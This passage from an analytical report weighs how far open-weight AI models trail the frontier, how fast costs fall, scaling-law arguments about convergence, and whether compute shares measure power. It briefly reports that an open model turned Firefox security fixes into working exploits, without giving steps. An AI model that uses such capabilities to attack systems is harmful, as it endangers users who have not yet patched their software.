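Part of the reason may be that the best score rises in jumps, when developers release new models. Suppose the best closed models score 150 in January and 160 in July, and an open model released in August scores 151. The first closed model to reach 151 was July's, so the open model counts as one month behind. If closed developers had improved steadily between the two releases, they would have passed 151 in January, and the lag would be more than six months. This effect matters less for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was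 about level with Fable 5.1, the model Raschka compared it with.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Open models were further behind in cybersecurity than in overall capability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open model in its October test, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

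| Test | When | Open models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | Best open models since January | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | Leading open models | about 7 months |

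Some of these differences are due to timing. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity result a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, so the result can't show whether Kimi narrowed that gap.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and about as good in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On CAISI's tests, the open model was therefore two months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, the opposite of Epoch AI's pattern. A third comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched GLM-5.2 with the newer GPT-5.4 and put the open model's lag at only 3.4 months. Because these evaluators disagree about the same model, differences of a month or two between methods don't mean much.

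Open models seem to lag further behind on benchmarks whose questions aren't public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on these private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. Developers may train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, and if developers of open models do this more, public benchmarks would understate the lag. But the private benchmarks might also test different skills, so training on public questions doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference.

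Open models small enough to run at home are further behind than larger ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the frontier. People who want a private copy but can't afford a server therefore have to use a less capable model.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these lags start from the date when a developer released a model to the public, which may be long after its own staff began using it. The full lag behind the developer is:

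Full lag = lag behind the public release + time the developer had that capability before release

If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before it released Fable 5.1, then Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind Anthropic on 3 December, not three.

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer thought their companies could release the strongest models safely, and some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back" and that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe.

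The description "far more powerful" comes from anonymous sources and isn't a score, but some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. These results show some of what the models can do, but we can't use them to calculate a lead in points or months.

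Developers also sometimes release a model only to a limited group, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which has strong cybersecurity skills. The chosen organisations got capabilities that the public didn't have, so there were at least three groups to compare: Anthropic's staff, its partners and everyone else. A comparison that uses a single release date leaves out the partners.

Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open models made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, because attackers would soon have similar tools. That is a good argument against relying on restrictions for years, but a few months' delay can still help defenders. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

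If developers disclosed their internal scores and dates, outsiders could calculate the part of the lag that comes before public release. Suppose a company reported that a model first scored 180 on 1 March, when 500 employees could use it. The company gave it to 50 partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 August, and an open model matched it on 1 November. The public would have been five months behind the employees and three months behind the partners, while people who needed an open model would have waited eight months. The number of employees and partners with access would also show how few people could use the model before its public release.

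Measuring this gap looks feasible. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, describes how Anthropic combined internal and external benchmarks into an ECI-style score when it evaluated Mythos Preview. The method can score a model that has taken only some of the benchmarks. But outsiders can't check scores on private tests, and a company could delay testing a model to make its lead look shorter. Developers would also have to agree on which version of a model counts, because its score changes during training. An independent evaluator could limit the first two problems by running the same private tests at fixed intervals.

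### Yesterday's level is cheap, but the newest isn't

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The study, done for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

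Zhu found, however, that each new model tends to enter at a price close to those of the models it surpasses. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Price of Progress* likewise found that the cost of running benchmarks on models had stayed flat or increased, "often to unexpectedly high levels".

Both can be true if, for example, the newest level of capability always costs $10 a task and the price of any given level then falls 13-fold a year.

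| Level of capability | Price in 2026 | Price in 2027 | Price in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New in 2026 | $10.00 | $0.77 | $0.06 |
| New in 2027 | | $10.00 | $0.77 |
| New in 2028 | | | $10.00 |

Someone content with the 2026 level soon pays almost nothing, but someone who always wants the best pays $10 every year. In this example, we can also convert a smaller budget into a lag. If a person can afford only 1/k of the newest level's price, the wait is:

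Lag in years = ln k / ln 13

Someone who can pay half the price waits about three months for it to fall that far, and someone who can pay a tenth waits about 11 months. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall faster at first, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. If that early rate lasted long enough, the wait for a tenth of the price would be about six months.

Other estimates of the fall in price are much lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to ten-fold per year. According to Zhu, an OECD index that adjusts prices for quality fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which works out at about 2.4-fold a year. Zhu's own index of prices per token fell only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, and didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

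These studies differ mainly because they measure different prices. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Suppose ten equally good models cost $1 each and an eleventh arrives at 10 cents. The lowest price falls by 90%, but the average falls by only 8%. The lowest price matters more to someone who can easily switch models, while the average matters more to customers who tend to stay with their provider.

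Zhu's data don't show that the cost of completing a task has fallen, which is what buyers ultimately care about. But they include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so they can't refute the 13-fold estimate either.

The last few points of quality can be expensive even when several good models are available. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 58 for Opus. A price-quality frontier charts the models that no other model beats on both price and quality, and it is steep between these two because Opus's three extra points double the price per token.

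Cheap open models put pressure on closed developers. But in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that the threat is smaller than it looks, because closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many people still pay for them. Once an open model can do a task, that task becomes very cheap, but by then some customers have moved on to harder ones.

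### Does a constant lag matter more when progress is fast?

A constant lag in months means a growing gap in capability if progress speeds up:

Gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years

Tech Jack Solutions, citing Epoch AI's index, reports that the frontier was rising by about 8 points a year before 2024 and about 15.5 points a year by May 2026. A four-month lag equals a gap of 2.7 points at the earlier rate and 5.2 points at the later one. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where the best model scores 50%, a model four months behind would score 43% at the earlier rate and 37% at the later one. If the frontier rose by 50 points a year, that model would score 16%.

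As with free and paid agents, the wider gap matters most when only the better model can do the job or when the two compete directly. It matters little for jobs that neither can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

For cybersecurity, how many months open models lag matters as well as how much less capable they are. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. If defenders always need three months to repair their systems, a constant six-month lag gives them enough time however fast AI improves. But if faster progress means that each new model finds twice as many weaknesses,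 repairs may take longer than six months, unless the defenders' own AI speeds them up.

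## Will capabilities spread even if compute does not?

Capabilities can spread even if compute stays concentrated, because extra compute improves a model less and less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a developer with a small, fixed budget eventually performs almost as well as one with a million times as much compute. "Meek" models are those trained or run on limited resources. Fogelson, Brown and the same three researchers (2026) generalised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, showing that the gap closes on some measures of performance and grows forever on others.

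### Loss, scaling laws and effective compute

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Training loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". We do this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 25%, its loss would be 1.39. At 50%, its loss would be 0.69.

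A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers use more compute, more data and larger models. The fall follows a power law, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Gundlach and colleagues use this version:

L(C) = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of calculations used in training. The loss cannot fall below 1.7, because no model can predict every word that people will write next. The loss above 1.7 is the reducible loss, and halving it always takes about 88 times as much compute (2 to the power of 1/0.155). Going from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore takes the same multiple as going from 0.8 to 0.4, for half the improvement.

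Effective compute also counts better algorithms as extra compute. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the calculations, it doubles the effective compute of everyone who uses it. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many calculations each year and that better algorithms make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets about 3.9 times as much effective compute every year. The largest developers also spend about 3.6 times as much each year as the year before, so their effective compute grows 14-fold annually.

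### The gap grows, then shrinks

Let a be the yearly growth in the small developer's effective compute, b the growth in the large developer's, and C₀ the amount both start with. After t years, the difference between their losses is:

Loss gap = A(aᵗC₀)^(−α) − A(bᵗC₀)^(−α)

Here A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. The floor is the same for both developers, so it cancels out.

Suppose effective compute grows 4-fold a year for the small developer and 16-fold for the large one, and both start with a reducible loss of 1.

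| Year | Large developer's compute divided by small developer's | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.807 | 0.651 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.525 | 0.275 | 0.249 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.342 | 0.117 | 0.225 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 0.117 | 0.014 | 0.103 |
| 15 | about 1 billion | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

The large developer pulls ahead at first, and the gap peaks at 0.25 after a little over three years. By then the large developer has removed most of its reducible loss, while the small developer is still improving. By year ten the gap has fallen to 0.10, even though the difference in compute has grown far larger.

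Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

Peak time = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α ln(b/a))

In the example, the peak comes after ln 2 / (0.155 × ln 4), or 3.2 years. With the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, it comes after 3.3 years. The date depends heavily on the exponent. An older scaling law had an exponent of 0.057, which puts the peak at nine or ten years.

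The small developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. In year ten it reaches a loss of 0.117, which the large developer reached in year five, so it is five years behind, and the delay grows by six months every year. Leading open-weight models have stayed only months behind the frontier, which suggests that their developers' effective compute has been growing almost as fast as frontier developers'. They are therefore poor evidence for a theory about developers whose budgets don't grow.

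### Does a small gap in loss matter?

Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to think loss tracks useful abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so two models with nearly equal losses should get nearly equal scores. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the large developer's advantage lasts longer but still disappears.

They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. With a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. In the worked example, that is 11 tokens at the peak and 26 in year ten. The models are becoming harder to tell apart, but 26 tokens is only a sentence or so. (A human reader would need far more text, because the ideal observer knows the exact probabilities that both models assign to each token.)

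The average loss over all text can also hide an important skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that can't add gives the right digit a probability of 10%, and a model that can add gives it nearly 100%. Learning to add then reduces the average loss by only ln 10 / 10,000, or about 0.0002. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they are unsure whether their model applies when AI systems learn from their own data instead of human text.

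Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Something similar seems to be true of open-weight models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, as measured by perplexity (another way to express loss). Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (range 35% to 75%). If loss accounts for only about half of progress, two developers' models could converge in loss and still differ greatly in capability.

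### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues therefore ask what happens if we replace loss with some other measure of performance, P(C), where C is effective compute. They assume that P is smooth and never falls as compute rises, since a developer whose new model is worse can keep using the old one. They call a measure "meek" if the gap closes for every starting amount C₀ and all growth rates with b > a > 1:

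P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

They call all other measures "mighty".

Their first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. If P can't rise above some ceiling, both developers' results rise towards the same limit, so the gap between them approaches zero. A test scored from 0 to 100% is therefore meek, whatever it tests. Loss is also meek, because it can't fall below a floor.

The second theorem covers measures without a ceiling. Such a measure is meek if and only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

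P(C) / ln ln C → 0 as C → ∞

This condition is extremely hard to meet, because ln ln C grows very slowly. Squaring compute, say from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ calculations, raises ln ln C by only ln 2, or about 0.69.

The boundary is ln ln C because the distance between the two developers on that scale settles at a constant. If both start with one unit of compute and grow at the earlier rates, the large developer always has the square of the small developer's compute, so they stay about 0.69 apart. With other starting amounts, the distance approaches ln(ln b / ln a). The gap in performance is roughly this distance multiplied by the slope of P on the ln ln scale, so it vanishes only if the slope approaches zero.

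| Measure of performance | Gap in year 5 | Gap in year 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − C^(−0.155) | 0.22 | 0.10 | closes |
| ln ln C | 0.69 | 0.69 | stays the same |
| ln C | 6.9 | 13.9 | keeps growing |
| √C | 992 | about 1 million | keeps growing |

The second theorem also requires that the slope on the ln ln scale eventually only rises or only falls. Without this condition, a measure could rise in one-point jumps that became increasingly rare. Its average growth would be slow enough to pass the test, but a one-point gap would reappear whenever the large developer had made a jump that the small one hadn't.

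A third theorem shows that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. This slower growth delays convergence but doesn't prevent it.

### Accuracy or longer tasks

The same improvement in AI can look small or large depending on what a user wants. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, a measure that can't exceed 100%. The other wants to give the agent the longest task it can complete with a tolerable chance of failure, and the length of that task has no upper limit.

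Suppose a task has n steps, the agent has a probability ε of getting each step wrong, and one mistake ruins the task. The longest task with a success rate of q is then:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

The table compares a cheap agent with a frontier agent now and later, when both have improved.

| | Error rate per step | Success on ten-step tasks | Longest task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
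| Cheap agent now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Frontier agent now | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Cheap agent later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Frontier agent later | 0.001% | 99.99% | about 69,000 steps |

The gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to one for the first engineer, who might switch to the cheap agent. For the second engineer, the frontier agent's advantage grows from a factor of 10 to 100.

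Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. They start with GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months, while a developer with a fixed budget moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formulas give the following results.

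| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

These figures are stylised, not forecasts, but they show how long a gap can take to close even on a bounded measure. The gap on one-hour tasks grows for more than three years, to about 34 percentage points, and doesn't fall to about three points until 2033. That later narrowing would be little help to someone who needed one-hour tasks done reliably in 2027.

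Bounded measures are sometimes the right ones for dangerous capabilities. If the main harm comes from a model being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, crossing that threshold matters more than further improvement. Developers with fixed budgets would eventually cross it too, so limits on compute would only delay them. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before such capabilities spread a "governance window", in which regulators have only a few large developers to watch. Other dangers, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, have no obvious ceiling.

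### The evidence so far

Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. They found that the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had narrowed considerably.

The results for training were less clear. Developers seldom disclose how much compute they use, so the team used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones stayed constant or grew. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027. But the largest gap in the data came in 2023–24, earlier than the theory predicted.

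I don't think either result is strong evidence. MMLU-Pro scores can't exceed 100%, so the gap would have to close eventually even if frontier models were pulling away on longer tasks. We also can't tell from these scores whether a gap that is still growing has yet to peak or will never close on the measures people care about.

### Being good or being ahead

Convergence does little to help someone competing directly with a better model. If a government awards a contract to whoever has the best model, the frontier developer wins even if its lead is tiny. Fogelson and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover such cases, because the outcome depends on more than one developer's performance.

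Games show the difference between being good and being ahead. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability:

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Studies of several board games have found that strength rises as a power of training compute. Suppose strength is the square root of compute, and two AI players and a human champion all start with a strength of 1. One AI's compute then grows 4-fold a year and the other's grows 16-fold, while the human doesn't improve. After five years, the AIs' strengths are 32 and 1,024. The weaker AI beats the human 97% of the time and the stronger one 99.9% of the time, so anyone who just wants to beat the human would find them almost equally good. But when the two AIs play each other, the stronger one wins 97% of the games.

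Gundlach and colleagues note that in games, extra compute may eventually stop helping as players approach perfect play. Business and war have no obvious equivalent of perfect play, so an advantage from extra compute could last longer there.

### When improvements stay private

The theory also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. But developers keep some discoveries secret, and many algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up example, in which a new design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run but 4-fold in one with 100,000 times as much compute.

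Fogelson and colleagues reply that bounded measures still converge as long as the small developer makes some steady progress. They are right, but the delay can be long. If the small developer's effective compute grows only 2-fold a year in the worked example, the gap in loss peaks at 0.47 instead of 0.25. It is still 0.33 in year ten and doesn't fall to 0.10 until about year 21.

Frontier developers may also have a growing private advantage from using AI in their own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, where capabilities have advanced at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Small developers can also use the public models for research, but not the stronger ones that Anthropic keeps to itself.

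### OpenAI's loss is falling faster

The scaling law implies that loss should fall more slowly each year if effective compute grows at a steady rate. In the worked example, the large developer's loss falls by 0.35 in the first year and 0.23 in the second, but OpenAI's recent results look very different from this pattern.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's base models on internal code kept out of training, to help developers compare their progress and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). METR's analysis of the data found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

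The faster fall doesn't show that diminishing returns to compute have ended. OpenAI's chart gives a date for each model but not its training compute, so a sudden increase in effective compute could have produced it without any change in the scaling law. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that this is the obvious explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This seems to fit the data, since the Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

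We can estimate how much effective compute would have had to grow:

Yearly fall in loss ≈ 0.155 × ln(growth in effective compute) × reducible loss

If the reducible loss on OpenAI's code was 0.5, a fall of 0.156 a year requires effective compute to grow 7.5-fold a year. That is less than the 14-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues assume for the largest developers, so the slow progress before 2026 would be the surprising part. But if the reducible loss was only 0.2, effective compute would have to grow about 150-fold a year, which would be hard to explain without a major breakthrough. These calculations use an exponent from other data, and it may be different for code.

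Nobody knows which is closer, because the floor is unknown. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the unknown floor is one of four weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki acknowledges. Another is that developers are hard to compare, so we also can't measure the current gap in loss between OpenAI and a small developer.

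The acceleration might be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss, and the test used only a small amount of code. Don't Worry About the Vase describes an artefact as possible but unlikely. If the acceleration is real, frontier developers may be pulling further ahead for now, as the theory allows. Loss can't keep falling at this rate forever because it has a floor, but we can't say when the fall must slow down without knowing where the floor is.

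### Compute used to run a model

Someone who only wants to run a model can catch up much faster than someone who trains one. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can spend one cent per million tokens, and assume that falling costs let this user run a model nine times as large each year. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so a model nine times as large takes about 81 times as much compute to train. Better training algorithms add a further factor of 2.8. The effective training compute of the best model this user can run therefore grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier.

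At those rates, a user who starts with a model trained on a millionth of the frontier's effective compute catches up in about five years and can then run the best model. But the developer would have to offer that model at close to the cost of running it, and prices of new models haven't fallen like that. The user would also have access to the model but no control over it.

The calculation also assumes that the model answers straight away, whereas reasoning models can spend a lot of compute on each question. One way to use extra compute is to let a model try a problem k times and check the answers. The success rate often follows a formula like this:

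ln(success rate) = −c × k^(−d)

Here c and d are positive constants. If c is 1 and d is 0.5, a user who can afford 100 tries fails 9.5% of the time, and one who can afford 10,000 fails 1% of the time. If their budgets grow to 10,000 and 100 million tries, their failure rates fall to 1% and 0.01%. The gap in success rates shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to one, but the poorer user now fails 100 times as often as the richer one, up from about 10 times. The ratio of failure rates could matter more than the gap to someone running a power station.

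More tries don't always help, and some models use extra tokens better than others. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that this could explain why OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend when broader capability measures didn't. If the hypothesis is right, buying extra tokens for a cheap model may not be enough to match a better one.

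People with little compute to spend on each task may also miss part of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on three, with a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speedup.

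Even if everyone had equally good models, people with more compute could still get more work done. Fogelson and colleagues leave this question for future research, but the arithmetic is simple. If checking a program for security flaws takes the same compute for everyone, a company with 1,000 times as much compute as a small firm can check 10,000 programs in the time the small firm takes to check ten. The number of tasks completed rises in direct proportion to compute, without limit, so the gap in completed tasks keeps growing for as long as the gap in compute does.

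## Can these numbers show who has power?

Figures on compute and access show who has the means to gain power over others, but not who has that power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes you favour, even when others resist. A company could own a tenth of the world's AI chips and have little power in this sense if its customers could leave at any time and a regulator could fine it for mistreating them.

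### From holding compute to holding power

To conclude that the few who hold the compute also hold the power, we need to show that other people depend on the compute, that they can't switch to another supplier, and that neither law nor votes can stop the holders from exploiting that dependence.

An HHI assumes that each company is controlled independently, so we need to check who controls them. If one investor controls two of five equally sized companies, counting those two as one raises the HHI from 2,000 to 2,800. Abeltino and colleagues describe other measures that follow control through chains of companies.

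Albert Hirschman, who introduced the sum of squared shares in 1945, was interested in dependence. As Akimitsu recounts, he argued that year that a large state could steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. He applied his index to each country's own trading partners, whereas an HHI for chip owners covers the whole market. The two can differ a lot. Suppose five equal AI suppliers serve ten hospitals. The market's HHI is 2,000 whether each hospital divides its work equally among all five suppliers or gives it all to one. But if a supplier drops a hospital, that hospital loses a fifth of its AI in the first case and all of it in the second.

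How much a supplier can demand also depends on the customer's next-best option. If a firm would lose $10 million without AI but could move to a rival for $200,000, it will leave rather than make concessions worth more than $200,000. If there were no rival, the supplier could demand up to $10 million. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. That implies an HHI of at least 2,580, but switching could still be cheap if the three offer similar products. Economists have long warned against inferring market power directly from concentration. Carl Shapiro, one of those Akimitsu cites, points out that a market can become more concentrated simply because efficient firms win customers.

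A dispute over the coding tool Cursor shows how much alternative suppliers matter. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026), OpenAI proposed in late August to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, because SpaceX had bought the company behind it for $60 billion. That gave Cursor about eleven weeks to find replacements. Cursor was better placed than an independent start-up would have been, because its new owner could offer xAI's models, but OpenAI's share of the world's compute would have been the same in either case.

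Some constraints on developers are informal. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Criticism like this can work only if people find out what a company is doing.

Ownership figures can understate a government's power over AI. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that an abrupt export ban led Anthropic to shut down its new models. The American government barely appears in the ownership figures, yet it decided whether Anthropic's customers could use those models.

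These constraints can weaken as a company grows. Akimitsu cites Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political influence, which can then protect its market power. A developer might eventually be able to change the laws that restrain it.

A holder can also gain power over people who don't depend on it. A state that used its compute to break into other countries' computers wouldn't need customers. Its power would depend on how well its targets could defend themselves.

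### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring power between pairs of actors instead of giving each actor a share of a total. It builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B if A can make B act differently. The table applies the paper's dimensions to an invented case in which a cloud company wants a start-up to stop training a rival model.

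| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | The chips that the start-up rents |
| Means | How A uses those resources | A threat not to renew the contract |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | What the start-up trains |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of an action | The chance of dropping the model rises from 10% to 70% |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to influence B | Rent that the cloud company might lose |
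| Cost to B | What B's response costs | The price of moving to another cloud |

Compute shares cover only the first row, and Kim and colleagues describe bases as inert by themselves.

The last row needs a clearer definition. The paper's text defines the cost to B as the cost of complying, but a diagram in it uses the cost of refusing. These costs have opposite effects, since the cloud company has more power if refusing would bankrupt the start-up and less if complying would.

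The index would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each could have power over the other three, which makes 12 one-way relationships. Each relationship has six dimensions, so the index would have 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the technology sector could be split into, say, ten separate actors. There would then be 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries.

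Kim and colleagues recommend using a version of the Delphi method to decide what goes into these entries. Experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously. The organisers summarise the answers after each round, and the experts can revise their views until the results settle. Anonymity is particularly useful because people from civil society might otherwise hesitate to contradict experts from large technology companies. The experts would choose the actors, indicators and data sources, and recommend who should keep the index up to date. Kim and colleagues think governments should have more power over regulation than companies do, so the experts wouldn't be aiming for equal power.

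The 2025 paper proposed a design for an index but gave no scores. It covered the first of the ten steps that the OECD recommends for building an index, and no scores appear to have come out by December 2026.

Kim and colleagues offer an initial judgement that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. Their evidence is that hardware costs have fallen, private investment has grown and capable models have become widely available. But these are all changes in bases, and the paper lists reducing power to resources as a common mistake. Widely available models could also strengthen universities and campaign groups. The judgement may be right, but it needs evidence about the other rows of the table.

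A related index, from Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* (2025), does have pilot results. It scores AI providers on how far the people affected can shape a system's goals, data, safeguards and use. The scores cover participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. They are more informative about constraints on providers than compute shares are. But a provider could consult the public widely and still have customers who can't leave.

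### How weights can decide the result

Even with complete data, someone would have to decide how to combine the entries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes weights as essentially value judgements. That includes equal weights, which imply that every indicator is worth the same.

Suppose we score two companies from 0 to 100 on how much compute they have and on lock-in, which is how hard it is for their customers to leave.

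| | Compute | Lock-in | Average with equal weights | Average with 40% weight on compute | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 42 | 30 |
| Company B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Company A looks more powerful than Company B with equal weights, but B looks more powerful if we lower the weight on compute to 40%. B also ranks first if we use the geometric mean, which here is the square root of the product of the two scores.

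In an ordinary average, a high compute score can make up for a low lock-in score. That seems wrong for power over customers, because a company can't force much on people who are free to leave, however many chips it owns. The geometric mean avoids this, since a zero on either score makes the total zero. But it also makes errors in low scores matter a lot. If A's true lock-in score is 20 instead of 10, its total rises from 30 to 42.

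Adding an indicator can also change the ranking. Suppose we split compute into chips owned and chips used, and each company's score is the same on both. If all three indicators have equal weight, compute makes up two-thirds of the index, and A leads 63 to 45.

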